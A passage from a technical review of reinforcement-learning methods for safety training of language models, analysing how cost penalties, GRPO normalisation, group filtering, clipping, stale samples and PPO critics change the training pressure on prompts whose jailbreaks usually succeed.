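This looks similar to the method of Peng and colleagues, who rectify each answer's cost and then average, but Pandit and colleagues average the costs first and then rectify. Their penalty therefore applies to the whole batch, and only when the average cost exceeds the limit. They state that the method enforces safety in expectation, "not per-sample", because they expect a limit on every answer to make training brittle.

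Suppose the limit is 0.1 and 5% of the prompts always get harmful answers with a cost of 1, while all other answers have a cost of 0. The average cost is 0.05, so the penalty is off even for the prompts that always fail. Safe answers offset harmful ones less here than in Safe RLHF, because a cost can't go below zero, so an extremely safe answer earns no extra credit. With a limit of 0.1, at most a tenth of the answers can have a cost of 1, but those answers could all be responses to the same few jailbreaks.

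When the penalty is on, a fixed λ doesn't guarantee a fixed penalty on each harmful answer. Pandit and colleagues otherwise keep the Safe RLHF training setup, which uses PPO. If their cost also passes through a critic, a prompt whose answers all have a cost of 1 still gets cost advantages of zero.

The word "certifiable" refers to a theorem. If λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward, then the best model under this objective exceeds the cost limit by at most ε. Like Wen and colleagues' equilibrium proof, the theorem describes the best possible model and doesn't show that training will find it.

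Tuned values of λ between 3 and 10 moved nearly half of the previously unsafe jailbreak answers to the safe side of the threshold. A fixed value of 30 moved all of them but made the answers much less helpful.

On 120 jailbreak prompts that were not in the training data, the finished model gave 14 harmful answers, compared with 98 for Safe RLHF. Pandit and colleagues scored these answers with their own cost model, which they had also used to train their language model. Human evaluators judged a separate comparison that varied the cost model and the objective independently.

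| Cost model | Training objective | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 36% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty weight | 30% |
| Absolute labels | Adaptive multiplier | 25% |
| Absolute labels | Fixed penalty weight | 6% |

Changing only the cost model helped more than changing only the objective, and changing both helped far more than the two separate gains combined. The new cost model had an advantage, because the prompts came from the same Pandit and colleagues collection that supplied its training data. Even so, this is some evidence that an accurate measure of harm matters at least as much as how training weights it.

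### Whether rankings move the zero line

Pandit and colleagues blame the rankings for the weakness of the original cost model. They argue that the rankings can outweigh the labels, because five answers to a prompt yield ten comparisons but only five labels. In their example, one safe answer has a cost of −0.9 and another safe answer repeatedly ranks as slightly more harmful. With twice as many comparisons as labels, the best-fitting cost for the second answer is about +0.1, which classifies it as harmful even though it is safe.

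Dai and colleagues' published loss doesn't have this imbalance, because every pair contributes two labels. Repeating the calculation with one label per comparison gives the second answer a cost of −0.45, well below zero.

The empirical complaint is harder to dismiss. On 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF test data, Pandit and colleagues found that the original cost model marked 422 of the 466 safe answers as harmful, while a version of their own model trained on the same data made 22 such errors. The original model's accuracy in this test was 58%, far below the 85% to 96% that Dai and colleagues reported, and the gap remains unexplained. A cost model with this bias would make nearly every group appear to contain only harmful answers, and the multiplier would rise in response to safe answers mislabeled as harmful.

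Rankings also have an advantage on difficult prompts. Dai and colleagues tried a plain safety classifier as the source of costs and found that it reduced harm much less than their combined cost model, possibly because a classifier doesn't have to distinguish between harmful answers, whereas the cost model learns from rankings which of two harmful answers is worse. Converting scores to probabilities shrinks the differences further. For example, raw scores of 5 and 8 become 0.993 and 0.9997. Absolute labels may therefore place the zero line more accurately but leave less signal in a group where every answer is harmful.

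### Standardizing helpfulness and harm separately

GRPO has no critics and instead standardizes scores by subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation. A version of Safe RLHF for GRPO can either subtract λ times the cost from the reward and standardize the result, or standardize reward and cost separately and then combine them. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) shows that this choice changes the effect of the multiplier λ.

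If the program combines first, the cost's effective weight in the final advantage is

λ · (standard deviation of the cost) / (standard deviation of the combined score)

Suppose the helpfulness scores in a group of eight answers have a standard deviation of 1. One answer is harmful and has a harm score of 1, while the others have a harm score of 0. Helpfulness and harm are uncorrelated, and both have a weight of 1. The standard deviation of the harm scores is √(1/8 · 7/8), or 0.33, and that of the combined score is √(1 + 0.11), or 1.05. If the program combines the scores before standardizing, the effective weight is 0.33/1.05 = 0.31 on harm and 0.95 on helpfulness, and the harm score contributes −0.83 to the harmful answer's advantage. If it standardizes them separately, both weights are 1 and the harm score contributes −2.65.

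Raising the multiplier λ is an imperfect fix. Going from 1 to 10 raises the effective weight on harm only from 0.31 to 0.96, and it lowers the weight on helpfulness from 0.95 to 0.29. With separate standardization, the weight on harm would be 10 and the weight on helpfulness would stay at 1. When the program combines the scores before standardizing, the weights also vary between groups. With four harmful answers instead of one, the weight on harm at λ = 1 would be 0.45 instead of 0.31. The program therefore gives less relative weight to harm on prompts where safe or harmful answers are rare.

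Girgis and colleagues standardize reward and costs separately, then give them weights that add up to 1. They use yes-or-no costs, so the limit is the share of attempts that may break a rule, and an attempt gets no extra credit for being very safe.

The tests cover a grid game, driving and mathematics, not harmful requests. In the game, an agent had to reach a goal and could step on lava or run low on battery in no more than 1% of cases. Combining the scores first made the agent too cautious, because the effective weights on the penalties were larger than the multipliers. Those weights can also be too small, depending on which score varies more within the group.

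The driving test gave the opposite result. One rule required the car to stay within the drivable area in 99% of scenes. Compliance on real scenes rose from 79% to 93% with separate standardization and to 89% with combining before standardizing, even though the multiplier for that rule had climbed almost to its maximum in the latter case. In the mathematics test, the reward favoured short answers and correctness was one of the constraints. A model with 7 billion parameters solved 89% of the problems with separate standardization and 73% with combining first. PPO with a critic and a multiplier also reached 89%.

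*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the same separation to robot arms that must avoid collisions. The multiplier rises when the average predicted risk exceeds a limit. The method scores harm as a probability of contact, so exact ties are unlikely. On its main simulated benchmark, it completed tasks without a collision 8.25 percentage points more often than the best alternative.

Separate standardization increases the weight on harm in any mixed group, but it can't create a harm signal when all the answers in a group are harmful and have the same harm score. Only helpfulness then affects the update, whether the program standardizes the scores before or after combining them. In Girgis and colleagues' method, a higher weight on harm at least reduces the weight on helpfulness, which weakens the push towards more useful harmful answers. Their driving experiments rarely tested this, because the model already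 obeyed the individual rules in 79% to 98% of real scenes before the constrained training began.

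## Where practical training departs from the theory

The proof that a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged assumes that training samples every answer from the current model, keeps every group, subtracts the baseline and takes one small step. Most real training programs rescale the advantages, drop some groups, clip the updates or reuse old answers, and any of these can change the safety pressure on a prompt with h near 1. Safety pressure here means the expected gradient on one prompt, except in the part on finite steps, which concerns the final harm rate.

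### Dividing by the standard deviation

Bay and Yearick prove that, with yes-or-no rewards, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation makes the update on a mixed group exactly

σ · (mean direction of the safe answers − mean direction of the harmful ones), where σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

Here k of the G answers are safe, and σ is the standard deviation. Without the division, the factor in front is σ². Since σ is never more than 0.5, dividing by it at least doubles every update, and the increase is largest for the most lopsided groups. In a group of eight answers, the update doubles if four are safe (σ = 0.5) and roughly triples if only one is (σ ≈ 0.33).

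At h = 0.99, nearly every mixed group of eight contains exactly one safe answer, so the expected update roughly triples too. The table gives the average size of the update for a choice between one harmful and one safe answer, where the two directions always differ by 1.

| Harm rate h | Without division | With division | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.464 | 2.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.079 | 0.209 | 2.7 |
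| 0.99 | 0.0087 | 0.0258 | 3.0 |
| 0.999 | 0.0009 | 0.0026 | 3.0 |

A developer could double or triple every update by choosing a larger step size, so the ratio matters only insofar as it differs between prompts. Division multiplies the update by a factor about 1.4 times as large at h = 0.99 as at h = 0.5. The expected update at h = 0.99 is then 18 times smaller than at h = 0.5, instead of 25 times. If the developer adjusts the step size so that prompts at h = 0.5 move equally fast with or without division, division cuts the time needed to bring h from 0.99 down to 0.5 by about a quarter. It also increases updates at h = 0.01 by the same factor as at h = 0.99, although those prompts hardly need it.

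The division would have a larger effect in larger groups. With very large groups, the ratio is 1/√(h(1 − h)), which is 10 at h = 0.99 and 2 at h = 0.5, and the gap between the two prompts shrinks to fivefold. Bay and Yearick calculate that a group of eight answers achieves, on average, 93% of this large-group update at h = 0.5 but only 54% at h = 0.95. The same formula gives 26% at h = 0.99. Reaching 95% takes 11 answers at h = 0.5 and 69 at h = 0.95. At h = 0.99 it would take more than 250, far beyond the group sizes that developers use.

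The division also changes what training maximises. Training without it raises the average safe rate, while training with it and very large groups raises the average of 2 · arcsin √(1 − h). On this second measure, raising a prompt's safe rate from 1% to 2% counts about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. Both measures are highest when every answer is safe, so the choice between them affects only which prompts training improves first.

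In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the hardest quarter of the prompts reached an average success rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. Some of that gain may reflect larger steps, since the share of the total update going to prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

To help only the failing prompts, a developer would need to weight prompts with success rates near zero differently from those with rates near one. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that asymmetric weights can help, particularly when training from scratch. Its theory also supports sampling more answers for prompts with success rates near zero, but the paper did not test this because computing power was limited.

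### Discarding silent groups

DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization) is a variant of GRPO that samples more groups than it needs and keeps only those with mixed rewards. A group whose responses all get the same reward provides no reward signal, so dropping it loses nothing in itself. The effect on a difficult prompt depends on what replaces the group.

If a difficult prompt's responses all receive the same reward and training replaces that group with one from another prompt, the difficult prompt still contributes as much as before each time it is sampled. The average update is larger because the batch now contains only groups with mixed rewards, but it grows in the same proportion for every prompt.

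The program could instead redraw answers to the same prompt until it gets a mixed group, so that every visit produces an update. This multiplies the expected update per visit by 13 at h = 0.99, but only by 1.01 at h = 0.5, which favours failing prompts much more strongly than dividing by the standard deviation does. At h = 0.99, each update takes an average of 13 groups, or about 104 answers. Spreading those answers over 13 ordinary visits would produce the same expected gradient, so redrawing gains nothing per answer. Its advantage is that every prompt visited provides a signal, even in a short run.

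Bay and Yearick also simulated redrawing silent groups. Of the three methods they compared, it improved the hardest prompts fastest, but it required 3.5 times as much sampling. Redrawing can't help at h = 1, where the program would sample forever without a limit. In the mathematics dataset behind the simulation, the model had failed 4% of problems in all 64 recorded attempts.

Some developers permanently remove prompts that the model always fails or always passes. Liu and colleagues did this before reinforcement learning in their study of reasoning models that refuse too much. They call these prompts "mathematically redundant" because a group of responses that all get the same reward produces no gradient.

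Dropping a single group of all-harmful answers loses no gradient, but a developer who removes the prompt also gives up all its future groups. A prompt with a harm rate of h = 0.99 has a 92% chance of producing eight harmful answers out of eight, so a filter based on eight answers would usually remove it even though its expected gradient isn't zero. Harm rates also change during training. If updates from other prompts lowered a prompt's harm rate from 1 to 0.9, 57% of its groups would be mixed, but the model couldn't be trained on those groups if the prompt had already been removed.

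Permanently removing a prompt therefore removes all of its own safety pressure, so any improvement on it has to come from training on other prompts. That training may often be enough. Liu and colleagues trained a 7B model on 400 harmful prompts and 220 harmless ones that passed the filter, and its harm rate on WildJailbreak fell from 55% to 3%. That average doesn't show what happened on prompts like the ones they removed. Reflection AI's filter for Beam avoids the problem because it drops only tasks the model already handles reliably.

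### The bias within mixed groups

The errors that Yang and colleagues found in mixed groups cancel once groups whose answers all get the same reward are included. Yang and colleagues also prove that when the rate of harmful answers, h, is above 7/8, every mixed group of eight overestimates the true average reward, because even one safe answer lifts the group mean above it.

Even within mixed groups, the shortfall is small. At h = 0.99, a lone refusal in eight gets an advantage of 0.875 instead of 0.99, or 88% of its true value. This is close to the 7/8 of the expected gradient that every prompt keeps. So subtracting the group mean doesn't weaken the expected gradient more for successful jailbreaks than for other prompts.

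The shortfall is much larger when the program also divides by the standard deviation. With the true mean and standard deviation, a refusal at h = 0.99 would have an advantage of 9.95, but in a group of eight it gets 2.65. The small group therefore loses about three quarters of the help that division could give, which is the same loss as in Bay and Yearick's group-size figures. Yang and colleagues prove that the division doesn't remove the bias.

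Redrawing silent groups removes the errors that balance those in mixed groups, so the advantages become too low on average. Training on the prompt still gets stronger, because every visit, rather than one in 13, now produces a mixed group, and this far outweighs the 12% reduction in each refusal's advantage. A biased advantage is therefore a poor guide to the strength of training on a prompt.

Yang and colleagues' own remedy keeps a running estimate of the model's overall success rate across batches and gives extra weight to prompts whose success rate is below that estimate. In safety training, this would strengthen the updates on prompts where h is high, but only in groups that contain a safe answer.

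### Clipping rare refusals

With a typical clipping margin of 0.2, a token in a good answer stops affecting the update once its probability rises to 1.2 times what it was when the program sampled the batch, and a token in a bad answer stops affecting it once its probability falls to 0.8 times the old value.

These limits are proportional, so they allow much smaller absolute changes in probability for rare tokens. Suppose the first word of an answer decides whether the model refuses, and the refusing word has a probability of 0.01. With a per-prompt baseline, a single refusal in a group of eight supplies 99% of the update in the yes-or-no choice. The limits stop the refusal's contribution once the refusing word reaches a probability of 0.012.

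With no baseline, training pushes only against the harmful answers. Their first word starts with a probability of 0.99, and training pushes this down until it reaches 0.792. By then, the probability of the refusing word could have risen to 0.208. Measured by the score z that sets the harm rate, this second limit allows a change 18 times as large as the first.

Clipping is therefore an exception to the rule that baselines don't matter. It has no effect on the first step after sampling, because no probability has moved yet, and training with small steps may never reach either limit. But when the limits matter, they stop the push towards refusals first. If a word's probability can grow by at most 20% per batch, a refusing word needs 22 batches in which the model refused to go from 1% to 50%.

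DAPO's "decoupled clip" loosens the upper limit but not the lower one, so that rare but useful tokens can become common faster. With an upper margin of 0.28, the refusing word could reach a probability of 0.0128 in one batch and would need 16 batches instead of 22 to reach 50%. This helps with successful jailbreaks, but the limit is still far tighter than the one on harmful answers.

In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) describe a general weakness of PPO, which gains little from further steps on the same batch because the gradient is zero outside the clipping range. When they trained Llama 3 8B on grade-school mathematics with increasingly outdated answers, PPO stopped improving.

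### Stale samples

Answers are slow to generate, so large training systems often produce them on separate machines while the model is still changing. By the time the program computes an update, the answers may come from an older version of the model. The proof about baselines then fails, because the old model's probabilities μ determine which answers appear, while the gradient belongs to the current model π. The baseline is now multiplied by

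Σ μ(y) · ∇ log π(y)

This sum is zero if μ and π are the same, but otherwise it usually isn't. Le Roux and colleagues show that the leftover term acts like a KL penalty. Lowering the baseline pulls the current model towards the old one, and raising it pushes the current model away. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) also interprets a lowered baseline as imitation of the older model's answers.

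To see how large the effect can be in the yes-or-no choice, suppose all the answers come from an old model with a harm rate of 0.99, and the program does not correct for their age. The table shows how much the expected update lowers the score z at successively lower harm rates for the current model.

| Current harm rate h | Fresh samples, any baseline | Old samples, baseline −0.99 | Old samples, no baseline |
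|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 0.98 | 0.0196 | 0.0099 | 0.0198 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.0099 | 0.099 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0099 | 0.495 |

Training on fresh samples speeds up as the model begins to refuse, because refusals appear more often in the data. This speedup never happens when training reuses old samples and keeps the old average as the baseline. At h = 0.98, the pressure is already only half of what fresh samples would give, and at h = 0.5 it is one twenty-fifth. A new batch of answers restores the pressure, so the amount lost depends on how long the old answers are reused.

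Dropping the baseline can fail badly when there are several harmful answers, even though it seems to solve the problem here. In the earlier example, harmful answers A and B have probabilities of 60% and 39%, and the safe answer has 1%. If the program keeps training on the old model's answers without a baseline, in small steps along the expected update, the model ends up giving B almost every time. A receives the largest penalty because it was the most common, and most of the probability it loses goes to B. The penalty on B doesn't grow as B becomes more common, because the samples still come from the old model. With a baseline of −0.99, training on the same samples leads the model to the safe answer.

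The standard correction is importance weighting, which multiplies each update by the ratio of the answer's current probability to its old one. This restores the true expected gradient, so the baseline no longer biases it. But the ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, so it is extremely noisy for long answers. PPO and GRPO use a separate ratio for each token, which corrects only part of the error.

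Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) prove in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* that, when the samples are old, only two kinds of update leave the best possible model unchanged. One weights whole answers. The other includes a KL penalty in the reward and subtracts a specific per-prompt baseline, for which the group mean is the natural choice. At the best model, every answer to a prompt has the same reward after the KL penalty, so subtracting the mean reduces each reward to zero and the model doesn't change. With a different baseline and no weighting, training would move away from the best model. A per-prompt baseline can therefore be part of what makes training on old samples correct, and a fixed penalty doesn't offer the same guarantee.

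In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) study the simplest case, in which a model trains on samples from an older model, with an adjustable baseline and no correction for the difference between the two models. If the baseline is below the old model's average reward, training settles on a model that is better than the old one and still gives varied answers. If the baseline is at or above that average, the model usually collapses onto a single answer. They recommend setting the baseline slightly below the average reward for each prompt, and warn that setting it too low slows learning. They reason that a model has little to learn from another model's failures, which it might never have produced itself.

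On a jailbreak with a harmful-answer rate of h = 0.99, lowering the baseline by 0.1 moves it from −0.99 to −1.09. Refusals then have an advantage of +1.09, but harmful answers also have a positive advantage, +0.09. According to Arnal and colleagues' formula, training on the old answers would raise the safe rate from 1% to about 11% and no further. A second round with new answers could then make the model fully safe. But when all eight answers in a group are harmful, the lowered baseline is −1.1, so each answer has an advantage of +0.1. Training on the group then makes harmful answers more likely, whereas under standard GRPO it would have no effect. At h = 0.99, 92% of visits to the prompt produce such a group.

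The experiments with this method used reasoning tasks, not safety training. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compared it with GRPO on seven mathematics benchmarks after training on old samples. The lowered baseline averaged 48.4% and GRPO 46.4%, though GRPO scored higher on three of the seven.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) found that a higher baseline helped when training deliberately sampled mostly bad outputs. Subtracting the average reward of those samples reinforced outputs that were "bad-but-not-the-worst", and the model quickly learned to produce them. The paper suggested using the average reward of the model's own answers as the baseline instead. This doesn't contradict Arnal and colleagues, because their old samples come from a model that is partly worth imitating,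 whereas safety training aims to move the model away from successful attacks. Developers who reuse a store of such attacks in safety training should therefore not take the baseline from that store.

Le Roux and colleagues give good answers full weight however old they are, but reduce the weight on a bad answer as the current model becomes less likely to give it. In the yes-or-no example with no baseline, their method gives exactly the same expected update as fresh samples while the harm rate is falling.

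### Finite steps

Even with fresh samples and no clipping, the baseline can change which policy training reaches after many steps. Chung and colleagues showed that a low baseline reinforces whatever answer the model has just sampled, while a high one gives most answers a negative advantage, so the model keeps sampling others.

One experiment had two actions and a baseline lower than either reward, equivalent to a baseline of −2 with safety rewards of 0 and −1. Out of 100 runs, the share that got stuck on the worse action rose with the step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%. Any baseline between the two rewards avoids this, because sampling either action then moves the model towards the better one. The average of yes-or-no safety rewards is always between −1 and 0, so an ordinary per-prompt baseline meets this condition, but the lowered baseline of −1.09 does not.

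Graded rewards are riskier because they can lead training to reinforce harmful answers. Suppose a refusal earns 0, a mildly harmful answer −0.3 and a severely harmful one −1. The average reward is below −0.3 whenever most answers are severely harmful, so training reinforces the mildly harmful answer each time the model gives it. Chung and colleagues' three-action problem has the same structure, and the average reward still worked as a baseline there, though sometimes slowly.

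*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* explains why the average reward works as a baseline. As a bad action approaches certainty, the average reward approaches that action's reward, so its advantage shrinks towards zero and training stops reinforcing it. The probability of the other actions then falls no faster than in proportion to 1/t after t steps, which is slow enough that the model will eventually sample each of them again. Without a baseline, and with positive rewards, that probability can fall exponentially, and the policy can get stuck on the bad action. The shrinking advantage that causes the worry about safety training therefore also keeps the model from settling permanently on a bad answer.

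The convergence that the theory guarantees can take a very long time. In a simulation with 20 actions, a model that started with an 88% probability of choosing the second-best action took about 8 million steps to move away from it. The rewards in that test were very noisy and the two best actions were almost equally good, so a jailbreak with a clear difference between safe and harmful answers should take far fewer steps. Still, the guarantee is of little use for a training program that visits each prompt three times.

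Both sets of results also rely mainly on the natural policy gradient. Chung and colleagues prove that the ordinary policy gradient reaches the better of two actions, but it may do so very slowly. Neither set of results comes from training a language model, so the size of the effect on jailbreaks is unknown.

The table compares the departures for a prompt with h = 0.99 and groups of eight, unless it gives another harm rate.

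| Departure | Effect on safety pressure | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing by the standard deviation | Strengthens it | 3.0 times the expected update, compared with 2.1 times at h = 0.5 |
| Replacing silent groups with other prompts | No change relative to other prompts | None |
| Redrawing the same prompt until a group is mixed | Strengthens it per visit | 13 times the update, for 13 times the sampling |
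| Permanently removing prompts that always fail | Removes the prompt's own pressure | All of it |
| Bias within mixed groups | No change on average | A lone refusal gets 0.875 instead of 0.99 |
| Clipping with a margin of 0.2 | Weakens it after the first step on a batch | The push on a refusing word stops at 0.012, up from 0.01 |
| Old samples with their own average as the baseline | Weakens it | Half the update at h = 0.98, one twenty-fifth at h = 0.5 |
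| Finite steps | Can go either way | Unknown for language models; up to 22% of runs failed in a two-action test with a very low baseline |

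## What a learned critic does differently

PPO's critic makes a new prediction after each token, so one part of a harmful answer can get a large penalty and another part almost none. The critic also learns gradually from many prompts, so its prediction for a new jailbreak can be wrong for a while. A group mean doesn't have this delay because it is calculated directly from the answers to that prompt.

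### A value after every token

Lambert describes the critic as an additional copy of the model that outputs a single number instead of a probability for each possible next token. Its value after the prompt, V₀, estimates −h, and its value after t tokens of the answer, Vₜ, estimates the negative of the probability that the unfinished answer will end up harmful.

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, worked out how to turn such values into advantages, originally for simulated walking robots. Their method, generalised advantage estimation (GAE), starts from the change in value that each token causes:

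δₜ = Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁, and for the last token, δ_T = R − V_T₋₁

The advantage of token t adds up this change and all later ones, with less weight on the more distant ones:

Aₜ = δₜ + λ·δₜ₊₁ + λ²·δₜ₊₂ + … + λ^(T−t)·δ_T

The developer sets λ between 0 and 1. The full formula also discounts later rewards, but developers usually turn this off when training language models. At λ = 0, a token's advantage is the change in value it causes. At λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel, leaving R − Vₜ₋₁, the final reward minus the value just before the token.

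### Credit for the decision to comply

Suppose the critic's value is −0.90 after a jailbreak prompt, −0.99 after a single-token opening that complies and −0.05 after one that refuses. If these values are accurate, the model complies about 90.4% of the time, since that is the rate at which −0.99 and −0.05 average to −0.90.

| Part of the answer | Critic, λ = 0 | Critic, λ = 1 | One perfect baseline for the whole answer |
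|---|---|---|---|
| Complying opening of a harmful answer | −0.09 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Rest of that answer | −0.01 in total | at most −0.01 per token | −0.10 per token |
| Refusing opening of a safe answer | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.90 |
| Rest of that answer | +0.05 in total | at most +0.05 per token | +0.90 per token |

The critic puts nearly all the credit on the opening of the answer, which largely determines whether the rest is harmful. The tokens that spell out the harmful instructions get almost no penalty, because by that point the answer will turn out harmful 99% of the time, almost whatever word comes next. Penalizing those tokens would mostly move probability from one harmful wording to another, so the missing penalty matters little, even though it looks like a worse form of the original worry.

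The critic doesn't change the average pressure on the choice between complying and refusing. If one score sets the probability p of complying, the expected gradient on that score at λ = 0 is −p(1 − p) · (0.85 + 0.09), or −0.081. With the raw rewards, complying earns −0.99 on average and refusing earns −0.05, so the gap is still 0.94 and the gradient is still −0.081.

Estimating values within the answer also helps when an answer changes direction. If the model starts to refuse and then gives in, with λ = 0 the refusing opening gets an advantage of +0.85 and the later tokens get a total of −0.95. GRPO would give every token of that answer an advantage of zero if the rest of the group were harmful too. An accurate critic can therefore reinforce the start of a refusal even when every answer in the batch ends up harmful.

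The penalty still shrinks as h approaches 1. If the critic's value is −0.990 after the prompt and −0.999 after a complying opening, compliance gets an advantage of only −0.009 at λ = 0. Safe RLHF's cost critic has the same property.

### Which errors bias the update

Collecting the terms in the GAE formula shows where each value enters:

Aₜ = −Vₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ) · (Vₜ + λVₜ₊₁ + … + λ^(T−t−1)·V_T₋₁) + λ^(T−t)·R

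The critic computes the first term, Vₜ₋₁, before the model chooses token t, so it is an ordinary baseline and errors in it average out. The value after the prompt is used only as a baseline. If it were −0.05 instead of −0.90, then at λ = 0 the complying opening would get −0.94 and the refusing one 0. The gap would still be 0.94, and the expected gradient wouldn't change.

The values in the middle term come after token t and depend on it, so errors in them don't average out. Their weight contains the factor 1 − λ, which is zero at λ = 1. Schulman and colleagues found that λ = 1 therefore gives an unbiased gradient however bad the critic is, while a lower λ adds bias only if the critic is inaccurate. They considered bias worse than noise because more samples don't remove it. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) state in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that any value function can be used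 without adding bias, but this is true only at λ = 1, because their derivation still contains the values of later positions.

The bias can remove most of the safety pressure. Take a critic whose value stays at −0.90 throughout the answer, whether the model complies or refuses. At λ = 0, both openings get zero, and only the last token gets −0.10 or +0.90. A higher λ passes some of that final surprise back to the opening:

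| Tokens between the opening and the end | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 100% |
| 500 | under 0.1% | 0.7% | 100% |

Refusals are often much shorter than harmful answers, which limits the damage. With a 20-token refusal, a 500-token harmful answer and λ = 0.95, the decision to refuse keeps about a third of its proper gradient, nearly all of it from the refusals. If both answers were 100 tokens long, it would keep 0.6%. At a low λ, a critic that wrongly assigns a higher value after compliance than after refusal could make compliance more likely.

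Setting λ to 1 avoids all this but adds noise, and experimental results are mixed on whether that is worth it. Yuan and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics, and it scored 29.4% on the AIME competition with λ = 1 in the policy update, 41.9% with 0.99 and 34.3% with 0.9. In *Start Classifying*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found that λ = 1 worked best in their setting.

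In *VAPO*, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) set λ according to the answer's length in tokens, l, using λ = 1 − 1/(0.05·l). They designed this formula for long chains of reasoning, and it gives a 1,000-token answer a λ of 0.98. In safety training, it would give a 20-token refusal a λ of 0, so the credit for the refusal's opening would depend entirely on the critic.

### When the critic has not learned an attack

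A critic may at first underestimate how often a jailbreak in a new style produces harmful answers. Suppose its value after the prompt is −0.05, as for a prompt the model handles safely, while the true harm rate is 0.99. At λ = 1, the opening of a harmful answer then gets an advantage of −0.95, nearly the full penalty. GRPO computes its baseline from the sampled group instead of learning it over time, so harmful answers in an all-harmful group get zero advantage from the first visit.

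The table shows how the critic catches up when the choice is between one harmful and one safe answer. Its values are calculated from the formulas, not measured.

| Critic's value after the prompt | Harmful answer | Safe answer | Share of the expected gradient that comes from harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | −0.95 | +0.05 | 95% |
| −0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 | 50% |
| −0.99 | −0.01 | +0.99 | 1% |

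The total expected gradient is 0.0099 in every row, so a slow critic doesn't strengthen safety training on average. It spreads the gradient over the many harmful samples instead of concentrating it in the rare refusals, which matters when a run visits each prompt only a few times. Clipping also interferes less, because it cuts off the gradient from rare refusals first.

How long this lasts depends on how fast the critic learns. If each visit closed a tenth of the gap, the penalty would still be 0.70 after three visits and would take about 22 to fall to 0.10. Training on similar attacks would shorten that. Yue and colleagues gave the critic twice the model's learning rate in their PPO baseline so that it could "keep pace with policy changes". In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built a critic that reasons in writing before it gives a value, and added a technique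 to keep it calibrated to the current model. They report that it generalises better to unfamiliar data. Such a critic would probably learn a new attack sooner, so the penalty on harmful answers would shrink sooner.

At a lower λ, the opening gets the large penalty only if the critic's value estimate drops there. Suppose the estimate stays at −0.05 after the model complies and drops to −0.95 a hundred tokens later, when the dangerous steps appear. With λ = 0.95, the opening gets about −0.005. Nearly all of the penalty goes to the tokens around the later drop, where changing a word does little to prevent harm.

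The delay can also weaken the penalty on harmful answers. If the critic still predicts −0.99 after the model has learned to refuse an attack, the remaining harmful answers get a penalty of only 0.01, and most of the gradient comes from the refusals.

The nearest published measurement comes from mathematics. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using PPO, with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, and measured the advantages on 2024 AIME problems. After 30 steps, the average advantage was −0.10 for wrong answers and +0.78 for correct ones. After 300 steps, the averages were −0.60 and +0.23. The critic had learned to overestimate the value of partial solutions that would probably fail. As with an unfamiliar attack, failures got larger penalties and rare successes got less credit than they would have with an accurate critic. Unlike the delay in the derivation, this error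 grew during training.

The large penalties didn't help. Zhou and colleagues also trained a critic to predict a probability for each of 101 narrow ranges of value, then averaged these into a single number for PPO. With this critic, wrong answers averaged −0.47 and correct answers +0.46. Across five competitions, the model solved 41% of problems at least once in 256 attempts before training, 48% after training with this critic, and 38% after training with the ordinary one. Both runs used λ = 1, so neither critic biased the expected gradient, and the difference must come from noise, clipping or the path that training took. The result is evidence against the idea that large penalties are enough to fix the model's behavior on prompts it usually fails. It may apply less to safety training, because a refusal is easier to find than the solution to a competition problem.

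### How accurate critics are

The usual way to check a critic is to stop an answer partway, have the model finish it many times and average the rewards. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) did this with 256 continuations per step for a 7B model on competition mathematics. The critic's value was within 0.05 of the average for at most 65% of steps. For most of training, the critic picked the best of five possible next steps sampled from the same point at close to chance level. Its errors grew towards the end of the solutions, perhaps because early steps look more like text it has seen. Replacing the critic with averages over nine extra continuations, and changing nothing else, gave a more accurate model.

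The critic had scored well, between 0.7 and 0.9, on the standard measure, explained variance, which is the share of the variation in its targets that its predictions account for. A critic can score well by predicting which problems are hard, even if it can't identify which steps help. According to *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026), explained variance can also mislead when developers train the critic with λ below 1. The critic's targets then include its own predictions, and explained variance can approach 1 while training remains unstable. The paper therefore uses λ = 1 for the critic's targets and 0.99 for the policy. The choice of target also matters for *EVPO* (2026), which uses explained variance to decide when to drop the critic altogether.

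Yuan and colleagues traced some failures to how the critic is initialized. Developers often start it as a copy of the reward model, which was trained to score only complete answers and tends to score unfinished ones lower. The critic's values then rise as the answer gets longer, which gives early tokens a spurious positive advantage. In their runs, the model's answers became much shorter and its accuracy collapsed. Training the critic on answers from the frozen model before PPO began, and using λ = 1 for its targets, raised the AIME score from 5.6% to 41.9%, against 35.8% for GRPO, which uses a group mean instead of a critic. *VAPO* added several other changes and scored 60%, compared with 11% without the critic's preliminary training and 33% without a separate λ for the critic.

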